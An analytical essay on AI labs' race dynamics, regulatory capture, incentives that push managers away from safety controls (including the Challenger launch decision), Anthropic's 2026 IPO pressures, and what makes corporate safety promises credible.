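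Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In an August post that thezvi quotes, he argued that the danger had become so great that nobody should be doing this research at a frontier laboratory, and that one company's decision to stop would make it easier for others to follow. In the example, this amounts to lowering the payoffs for racing. If the risk of catastrophe made racing together worth −1 to each company, and racing alone were worth 2, each would do best to go slowly whatever its rival did. Irving acknowledged that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is, and that laws or treaties would be better than stopping alone.

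Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, thinks the companies feel trapped. He proposed an industry agreement with narrow exemptions from competition law that would let companies share safety practices, pay for outside evaluation and coordinate delays. Such an agreement could provide both proof and penalties if the companies gave the evaluators enough power, but it would still leave out China.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins the race, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures "enmity", or how much the team minds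 losing.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by *d*, and a team's safety is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. Letting the leader win gives the other team *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety at or below *d*/*e* to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

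A bigger lead therefore allows more caution, which agrees with Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Having more teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger. Information about rivals' progress can too, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks. This is awkward for OpenAI, because competitors can learn from its perplexity scores how capable its models are but not how carefully it trains them. The scores may still help companies agree on a limit, a possibility that this model of competing teams leaves out.

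### Are these requests regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it can keep newcomers out. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic on 12 September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt.

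When controls favor large companies, the usual reason is a fixed cost. If audits, security and reports cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source, reports a similar objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He thinks that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei pays no attention to whether officials with the power to stop AI would use that power well.

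Amodei has partly answered both points. His proposed law would exempt smaller companies, so a start-up like Argil would have no new duties. In June he also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions by the government. But a company would lose the exemption when it starts to train frontier models, which is when it begins to threaten Anthropic and OpenAI. The cost of complying could therefore still protect the leaders from new frontier competitors, though public funding for the required tests would weaken this effect.

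Two of Amodei's other demands are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Companies that want protection from regulation usually ask for a federal law that overrides state laws and for relief from lawsuits. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be able to set stricter rules than the federal law, and that obeying the federal law should not protect companies from liability. Amodei was giving up the uniformity that had made national rules attractive to drug companies in the 1970s. thezvi is less confident about the proposed risk reports, because companies could write them to satisfy the law without showing what they really think.

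Other critics see no need for a slowdown. thezvi attributes much of this disagreement to different expectations of progress, since someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology has no reason to accept the burdens of a plan to restrain it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* compares Amodei's essay with warnings its author has heard since 2019. Sacks and other prominent Silicon Valley figures argue that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

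Familiar warnings can still be true, and some evidence of acceleration now comes from outside the executives' own statements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. It attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. The estimate supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down, but it does not show that a slowdown is the right remedy.

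On China, Amodei wrote in September that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compared an agreement to slow down to Cold War treaties that limited missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. Such an agreement would be harder to verify than those treaties, because inspectors could count missile silos, while a country could train an AI model in an ordinary-looking data centre.

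In early December, other critics argued that Amodei had asked for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, then a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in a model of AI progress made by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were limited because research would continue with the previous model.

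In September Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. Four months would be a sixth to a third of that, though the calculation depends on one model of a process nobody has observed. If it is roughly right, the companies could accept the waiting period without giving up much, so their support for it is weaker evidence that they are willing to make sacrifices.

### Telling a sincere request from a self-serving one

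Sacks tests a company's sincerity by whether it slows down before anyone forces it to. Doing so is good evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted to hinder others would have no reason to slow itself down first. But a company that keeps racing isn't necessarily insincere, and its racing is weak evidence that it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a company that prefers a slow pace for everyone will race until a rule binds its rivals.

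OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's postponement of its next training run in November only partly pass the test. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders saw neither the original date for Anthropic's run nor any independent test of when it may begin. Investors' reactions don't help much either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, perhaps because investors expected a law to protect the company, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

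A better test is whether the company still supports a rule when it would delay the company's most valuable product. A company with a lead can gain from a freeze because it keeps everyone in place, and a company that has fallen behind can gain time to catch up. Support that lasts when a company's competitive position changes is therefore more convincing than support at any one moment. Supporters could also state in advance which of their own recent projects the rule would have stopped. Pachocki could not do this while his proposal contained no number.

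A company that sincerely supports controls should also accept having independent officials draft and enforce them, and its lobbyists should not try to weaken the clauses its chief executive praised. Public lobbying records show how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but rarely what its lobbyists asked for.

American politics may soon provide such evidence. Democrats won large victories in the November midterm elections, which made safety legislation more likely. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported three bills to tighten exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and that lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill due before the end of 2026. Supporting these bills fits the companies' condition that rivals must slow down too, but it requires little sacrifice from the companies because the bills would mostly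 restrict chip suppliers and Chinese developers. A compulsory waiting period would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, so their lobbying on that clause would be much better evidence of what they are willing to accept.

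## What inside a firm pushes managers away from controls?

A chief executive can sincerely ask Congress for a waiting period while managers lower down have good reasons not to want one. They have a launch date, a budget that depends on output, and a bonus or promotion that depends on both. The harm a control prevents would mostly fall on other people, perhaps years later. A manager can therefore favour controls in principle and still go ahead when a test threatens a deadline.

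### When a manager gains from a risk the firm should avoid

A hypothetical company is about to start a project with a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it $2 billion. Three months of extra testing would remove the danger, but the delay would cost $10 million. Going ahead without the testing would cost the company $20 million on average (1% of $2 billion), so it should wait.

The R&D manager in charge faces different payoffs. If the project misses its date, the manager loses a $60,000 bonus. If the accident happens, the manager loses a job and a reputation worth $500,000. The chance of that is 1%, which makes the average loss $5,000, so a manager who considers only the money goes ahead.

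| | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of going ahead | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $10 million | $20 million | Wait |
| Manager | $60,000 | $5,000 | Go ahead |

The company should wait whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.5%, but the manager gains from waiting only when it is above 12%. Between those figures, the manager's pay rewards taking a risk that the company should avoid.

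Most managers care about more than money, and many would wait because they don't want anyone to get hurt. But nobody knows that the chance of harm is exactly 1%. A manager who hopes to keep the bonus may sincerely come to believe it is 0.2%, and if it were 0.2%, the company should go ahead too.

Some changes to pay or liability reverse the manager's choice, and others are too small:

| Change | Manager's cost of waiting | Manager's average cost of going ahead | Choice |
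|---|---|---|---|
| An accident costs the manager $3 million | $60,000 | $30,000 | Go ahead |
| An accident costs the manager $7 million | $60,000 | $70,000 | Wait |
| The company pays the full bonus if safety caused the delay | $0 | $5,000 | Wait |
| Waiting costs $20,000 of bonus and an accident costs $2.5 million | $20,000 | $25,000 | Wait |
| The company checks half of all projects and takes $120,000 from managers who skipped the tests | $60,000 | $65,000 | Wait |

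Personal liability alone would have to exceed $6 million to work. Few managers own that much, and insurance often covers part of what directors and senior officers owe. A penalty for skipping the tests can be far smaller because the company is much more likely to discover a skipped test than to suffer an accident.

Protecting the bonus costs the company $60,000 and saves it $10 million on average. But the company cannot easily tell a prudent delay from a badly run project, because no one sees the accidents that testing prevented, and a manager who is running late for other reasons could blame safety.

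Promotion makes the problem worse over time. If a manager goes ahead on ten such projects, each with a 1% chance of an accident, the chance of avoiding an accident on all ten is about 90% (0.99^10). About nine in ten reckless managers will therefore have met every deadline, while their careful colleagues will have ten delays to explain. A company that promotes people for delivering on time will tend to fill its senior posts with reckless managers, and may believe it has chosen people with good judgement.

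A company's calculations can also leave out harm to other people. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the "judgment proof" problem, in which someone who cannot pay for all the harm they cause has too little reason to prevent it. If the $2 billion of harm fell on the public and the company had only $600 million, bankruptcy would limit its loss to $600 million. Its average cost of going ahead would then be $6 million, less than the $10 million cost of waiting, so even a manager who perfectly served the shareholders would proceed.

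Delay between the decision and the harm has a similar effect. If the manager has an even chance of leaving before an accident happens, and would then escape the blame, the $5,000 falls to $2,500. A chemical that causes cancer after twenty years, or an AI model that a criminal copies and then misuses, may never affect the career of the person who approved it.

### Deadlines, investors and restless staff

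Pressure for quick results is common in R&D. Gartner reports that 69% of R&D leaders feel pressed towards short-term work, but it sells research and advice to these leaders, so it gains if they think they have a problem it can help with. The finding is also about the choice between quick and slow projects, and a quick project can be safe.

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, reports a survey of 401 senior financial executives, mostly American. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as R&D, advertising and maintenance, and more than half said they would delay a new project, even at a small cost to the company's value. These answers are more believable than a declaration of support for safety because they are unflattering to the executives who gave them. Safety testing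 is also discretionary where no law requires it, and it rarely brings in revenue during the quarter in which the company pays for it.

R&D budgets also discourage managers from pausing research. If a manager halts a team of 40 people who each cost $300,000 a year, a three-month wait costs $3 million in pay, and the manager has no result to show when the company sets next year's budget. The leaders in the Innovation Research Interchange survey mostly measured R&D by revenue growth and new products, and a halted project contributes to neither.

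Researchers may also leave a firm that pauses. Ambitious researchers want to work on the best systems with the most computing power, and a rival that has not paused can offer both. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A research manager who pauses could lose the people needed to resume work, as well as the safety researchers who asked for the pause.

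OpenAI's staff showed their power over the board in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The dismissal had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dispute was about leadership rather than a particular safety test, and many staff simply trusted Altman. Still, a board considering a halt now knows it may have to persuade the staff.

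Staff can also push managers toward controls. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and a company with a reckless reputation may struggle to hire people like them. Managers who fear departures therefore have to guess who would leave if they paused research and who would leave if they continued.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before the launch, the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against it and then reversed its advice, according to the 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident.

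Forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to fill a gap. Thiokol's engineers, among them Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, therefore argued in a conference call with NASA that the launch should wait. They recommended a minimum of 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest earlier launch, when gas had got past one of the seals. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented this recommendation.

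NASA's booster managers attacked the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy pointed out that gas had also passed a seal on a warm day, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another manager said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour.

Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again, but the four senior managers in the room made the decision without them. When Lund hesitated, Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, told him to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund then voted with the others, and Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so another vice president signed it in Utah.

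The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". The company was negotiating a new booster contract with NASA, which had been considering a second supplier. Lund gave the Commission another explanation. A contractor normally had to prove that its rocket was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove it would fail, and he couldn't. If stopping a launch requires proof that the rocket will fail, a manager with incomplete data has to approve the launch.

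The data linked cold to O-ring damage more strongly than either side realised during the call. Mulloy based his objection only on the flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place at both high and low temperatures. The Commission included the flights without damage and found damage on only three of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. Someone could have made that comparison in a day, but a deadline of a few hours made it much less likely.

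In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the people involved had largely followed NASA's procedures. She had expected to find rule-breaking, but she rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. The decisive errors had come earlier. Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

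NASA even treated the damage as evidence of safety. Tests suggested that a ring could erode three times as far as it had and still seal, and managers called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected that a ring designed not to erode had no safety margin once it eroded. He also reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

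The 24 safe flights before Challenger could hardly settle that disagreement. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the engineers were right, and success was almost certain if the managers were. A run of safe flights therefore fits both estimates nearly equally well, but people who have lived through one tend to feel that it proves the optimists right.

The Commission's account and Vaughan's suggest different remedies. If Thiokol's managers gave way to a customer, different incentives might have stopped them. If they honestly saw the damage as normal, different incentives would have changed little, and they needed someone who still remembered the original standard. Both accounts are probably partly right. Over several years managers had gradually come to accept the damage, but the engineers recognised the danger that night, and commercial pressure helps explain why their superiors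 overruled them.

Thiokol later gave up $10 million in fees and its profit on redesigning the joint, but it continued to make the boosters until the shuttle retired in 2011. After McDonald and Boisjoly told the Commission what had happened, Thiokol moved McDonald to a lesser job, until protests in Congress led it to put him in charge of the redesign. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, and he left the company.

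### People who argue for ethics inside technology firms

Technology companies have since hired people to raise such objections. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed some of them for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The interviewees had to bring ethical concerns into product development, mostly without the authority to give orders. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for new practices, much as a founder has to win customers.

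The interviewees met three obstacles. Product teams organised their work around launches, so anything that might delay one started at a disadvantage. Companies set goals in numbers, but the interviewees could seldom put a number on a harm that had not happened. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, so they had to start again with new colleagues. As a result, company policy on ethics had little connection with what teams did.

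Ali's team reported that people who raised concerns took a considerable personal risk, and that those from marginalised backgrounds took the most. In one public case, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her position in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while she said the company had fired her. An employee who objects takes the risk personally, but if the objection prevents a disaster, the benefit goes mainly to the company and the public. The R&D manager in the invented example faced the same imbalance.

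Other studies found similar obstacles. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* and found that companies often acted only in response to outside pressure. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, mostly software engineers, about their ethical concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because they could not risk losing their jobs or, in some cases, their visas. Lancaster, Schulenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI professionals about biased systems and found that organisational obstacles prevented people who knew how to reduce the bias from doing it. They concluded that a lack of technical skill was not the main problem.

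These studies mostly report the advocates' side. The managers who overruled them might say the complaints were vague and arrived a week before launch, and sometimes they would be right. The concerns were also mainly about bias, privacy and surveillance. A company has far more to lose from a catastrophe, which should help advocates of safety. But a biased product soon has victims who complain to journalists, while a catastrophic risk has no victims until the disaster happens. If companies respond mainly to outside pressure, that pressure may come too late.

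### Anthropic's prospectus and its share price

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the risks to their business in a prospectus. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Turkish newspaper also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue. That is more than $9 billion, whether the quarter was the second or the third of 2026. An Anthropic manager who delays a model by three months therefore delays the company's main source of income.

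A firm's customers need not wait through a delay. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. Many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Those who move to a rival during a delay may not come back.

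Contracts for computing power also make a pause expensive. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts, including one with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from 2027. It must pay for the rest even if a pause leaves the computers idle.

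Anthropic could nonetheless afford a short delay. It had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June. If a delay cost it a fifth of the third quarter's revenue, it would lose about $3.4 billion, less than 3% of that sum. In the opinion article *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) recommends that before boards approve a launch, they have the finance chief calculate the effect of a 90-day delay, including on compensation. Such a calculation would show managers how much of their fear is justified.

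The need to grow is probably a stronger pressure than any shortage of money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% and the company returned to an operating loss. After a briefing on its finances, prospective investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A fall in technology shares then lowered the estimates further. The first cut better shows how investors react to slower growth, although they may have learned other things at the briefing.

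Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and opened 34% above their $83 offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at about $97, up 17%, on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The Paypers puts the seven founders' combined stake at about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and expects thousands of current and former employees to become millionaires on paper.

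Owning shares gives staff a reason to be careful that an annual bonus does not, because a serious accident would lower the share price. In the invented example, a manager who owned more than 0.55% of the company would choose to wait, because going ahead would put too much of the value of those shares at risk. Few employees own that much of a large company. The share price also doesn't reflect harm that the company never pays for, and staff who can sell early may avoid the loss.

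The prospectus also gives some evidence that investors tolerate caution. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to protect the model from theft. Investors still bid up the shares, which rose again on 30 November when Amodei announced the delay publicly. But Tech Trenches points out that the products arrived on schedule, including two new models ten days before the listing. Investors have not yet shown how they would react if the newly listed company held back a finished model that customers were waiting for.

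Anthropic did hold back a model, Claude Mythos, from general release between February and June, while the company was still private. Amodei has said that this probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. He also lists strict filters on biological questions and a refusal to sell to Chinese-based companies among its costly choices, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. So the pressures on managers are strong but do not decide every case, at least when the chief executive favours delay.

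Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus, to sound like a normal company. He also takes the prospectus to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. If that reading is right, a manager who slows research on self-improving AI is delaying the central business plan, and would need unusually strong support from senior leadership.

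CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The company also warned that it might discover some capabilities only after releasing a model, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). It would earn the revenue immediately, while customers and strangers might suffer the harm later. Such warnings are poor evidence of what the company would do, because lawyers include every risk they can think of to protect it from lawsuits. But they show that its leaders knew of the danger when they set its targets.

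Under Anthropic's safety policy, Sharma explains, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the company's risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. As chief executive, Amodei therefore has to wear both of Lund's hats, the engineer's and the manager's. He is better protected than Lund was. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Investors who dislike a delay can't easily vote him out, but they can sell, and the fall in price would hurt every employee who holds shares.

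## What makes a safety promise believable?

Anthropic's founders have enough votes to protect a decision to delay a dangerous model, but nobody else can be sure in advance that the company will decide to delay. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s, mostly in bargaining, economic policy and supply contracts. Their work explains why a sincere promise can fail and how a firm can make its promises believable.

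### Good plans that fail when the time comes

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government may abandon a sensible plan even when its policymakers are not "stupid or evil". In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost of dams. The government can announce that it will never build dams, but people who expect it to do whatever is best at the time build houses anyway, and the government then builds the dams. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is best when the government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

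A safety threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose a company announces that it will stop work on any model that shows a certain dangerous ability. If managers don't believe the promise, they will sign contracts and commit to delivery dates as if the threshold did not exist. When a test reveals the ability, stopping would waste all that work, and continuing with a few extra safeguards may look like the better choice, even to leaders who meant the original promise.

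One way to make a promise believable is to give up the option of changing one's mind. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him when he calls this his final offer. But if he makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000. The seller can then see that he will not go higher.

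Schelling points out that the seller could get around the bet by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it. Who would receive the penalty therefore matters as much as its size. If a company commits to paying the government a large sum for breaking a safety promise, it can later ask for a waiver, and officials who want the company's product may agree.

### Cheap talk and hostages

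Words can carry some information even when lying carries no penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a model in which a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then acts. The sender gives only a rough account of what it knows, and the account can be more informative when the two sides want similar things.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while officials consider every level equally likely. Officials want rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, and the company wants them 0.1 less strict. Each side dislikes rules that are stricter than it wants as much as rules that are laxer by the same amount. If officials believed exact figures, a company with a model at 0.8 would report 0.7, so exact figures can't be credible. The most the company can credibly report is whether the danger is above or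 below 0.7. If it wanted rules at least 0.25 less strict, officials could learn nothing from its reports.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik) contrasts models of talk that others cannot check with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If outsiders can repeat a company's safety tests, its silence is also informative, because a company with good results would want to publish them.

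A firm can also back its promises with a hostage, something valuable that it loses if it breaks them. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) applies this idea to supply contracts. Suppose a supplier must spend $10 million on equipment that only one buyer's order requires, and the buyer has a 20% chance of cancelling. The supplier must charge $12.5 million for the equipment to break even, since it is paid only 80% of the time. If the buyer agrees to pay the $10 million even when it cancels, the supplier can charge $10 million. The buyer pays the same on average, but it no longer cancels orders that are still worth completing, so it keeps the gain from them. Similarly, a firm that posts a safety bond might get cheaper insurance or attract more cautious customers.

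A safety bond should be valuable to the firm without enriching whoever decides that the firm has broken its promise. Otherwise, that person may be tempted to invent a breach in order to keep the bond. For the same reason, Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally, and must send one as a hostage to show good faith, to send the ugly one, because the captor has less reason to want her.

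### When keeping a promise pays

These ideas lead to a simple condition. A firm that cares only about money keeps a promise if

cost of keeping it ≤ chance of detection × loss if detected.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) derives a similar condition for a hostage, which must be worth more than the gain from abusing the other side's trust. In its basic model, a party that breaks its promise always loses the hostage, so the chance of detection is 100%.

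Suppose a company would lose $300 million by keeping a promise to delay a product, and $500 million if others caught it breaking the promise.

| Chance of detection | Average loss from breaking the promise | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $150 million | Breaks it |
| 60% | $300 million | Just keeps it |
| 90% | $450 million | Keeps it |

With a 30% chance of detection, the company would keep its promise only if getting caught cost it at least $1 billion. Even with a 90% chance, it would break the promise if the delay cost more than $450 million. A company may therefore keep a promise while its product is minor and break it when the product becomes its main source of income, even if its leaders stay the same.

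Punishment usually requires several things to go right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that outsiders learn the company crossed its threshold, an 80% chance that they can then prove it carried on, and a 70% chance that someone then imposes the penalty. The chance of punishment is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, and the average loss is about $250 million, so the company breaks its promise even though each step is likely to succeed.

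A company may find it cheaper to rewrite a safety promise than to keep or break it. If publishing a weaker version would cost $50 million in bad publicity, the company will do that whenever keeping the original would cost more. A penalty of $500 million, or even $5 billion, for breaking the promise then makes no difference.

### Five questions to ask about a safety promise

The condition suggests five questions, which the table applies to two invented promises.

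| Question | "We will pause if a model becomes too dangerous" | A stricter promise |
|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger observable? | No, "too dangerous" has no agreed meaning | Yes, a stated score on a named test |
| Who decides that it has been met? | The chief executive | An evaluator whom the company cannot dismiss |
| Who outside can check? | Nobody | Evaluators with access to the model and test records |
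| What does breaking it cost? | Some bad publicity | A $500 million bond that a third party holds |
| How hard is it to rewrite? | The company posts a new version online | The company needs a year's notice and the evaluator's consent |

Schelling, writing about threats, recommended tying a commitment to visible acts instead of intentions, even if the dividing line has to be arbitrary. AI companies' first voluntary commitments to the White House, in July 2023, did not meet this standard. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), they covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". There is no agreed measure of overall power, and the frontier moves whenever a rival releases a better model. A company that only matched the best existing model could argue that the commitments did not apply to it, however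 dangerous that model was.

If the trigger in a safety promise is vague, whoever judges it will face pressure to find that the company has not reached it. Schelling noticed that when the limits in a threat are unclear, both sides prefer to conclude that nobody has crossed them, because carrying out the threat would hurt both. Investors, customers and managers may have a similar preference when a company nears a safety threshold. Schelling also describes how a negotiator who has to retreat looks for an "excuse", preferably a new interpretation of the original commitment that others will accept. A company could decide, for example, that a worrying test result came from a flaw in the test. Sometimes this will be true, which makes the excuse hard to reject.

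Outsiders cannot observe how careful a research team is, but they can check whether it ran a test and when it started training a model. Schelling gives the example of a firm that pays sales staff by how much they sell because it cannot measure their effort. But a team that has to show completed tests may choose easy ones.

A penalty also has to be one the firm would actually bear. A court judgment that arrives after ten years, or a fine the firm can negotiate down, counts for less than its stated amount. A company could also require notice before it weakened a safety promise, so that it could not rewrite the promise as soon as it became expensive. Kydland and Prescott similarly suggested that legislated rules for economic policy might take effect only after a two-year delay. They also wanted rules simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker departed from them.

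### Should a promise be rigid or flexible?

Flexibility is appealing. The economist Stanley Fischer recalled in 1988 that, until 1977, the case for fixed monetary rules looked weak because a central bank free to choose could always do whatever a good rule required. Rules also become less suitable over time. Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow by a fixed percentage each year, but Uneasy Money, an economist's blog, discusses the objection that such a rule would often leave people with more or less cash than they wanted to hold.

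A safety threshold could go wrong more easily because researchers know less about the danger. One AI researcher interviewed in 2025 expected any threshold chosen then to look silly later. If the test misses the real danger, the firm can carry on and truthfully say it is keeping its promise. If the threshold stops harmless work, the mistake hurts the firm. Schelling also warns that giving up flexibility is needless if the other side cannot see that one has done so.

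A firm usually most wants to revise a safety threshold when the threshold starts to cost it money. The firm may have new evidence, or it may have found a reason to believe what suits it, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

In an invented example, stopping costs a firm $300 million. There is a 75% chance that the firm's safety threshold is right and stopping prevents $2 billion of harm, and a 25% chance that the threshold is mistaken and stopping prevents nothing. Always obeying the threshold produces an average net benefit of $1.2 billion. Revising it only when it is wrong produces $1.275 billion, and revising it whenever stopping is expensive produces nothing. Letting the firm revise the threshold is therefore better only if the chance that it will do so honestly is above 94%.

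If the threshold is as likely to be wrong as right, that figure falls to 82%. If the chance that it is wrong reaches 85%, a rigid promise gives no benefit on average. People who distrust today's tests or trust the company therefore have good reason to prefer flexible promises, while critics who think the danger is clear and the company's judgement unreliable have equally good reason to want rigid ones.

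A safety promise can bind a firm and still allow changes if some changes are harder to make than others. The firm could tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only after a delay and with an outsider's consent. Williamson found that businesses face the same difficulty with long contracts, which never cover every event, and that they often let a knowledgeable arbitrator fill the gaps. An arbitrator can correct a mistaken threshold so that the firm doesn't decide alone, but settling a technical dispute may take longer than a fast-moving project allows.

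### When conscience or reputation can replace penalties

Most people are not as selfish as the firm in the formula. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* discusses evidence that people dislike lying even when they would lose nothing by it. If breaking the promise in the earlier example would trouble the leaders as much as losing $150 million, they would keep it even with a 30% chance of detection. Conscience is most useful when keeping the promise costs a modest amount and the person who made it still makes the decision. It is less reliable when a committee shares the responsibility or a successor inherits the promise, and it does little to restrain leaders who have convinced themselves that the danger is small.

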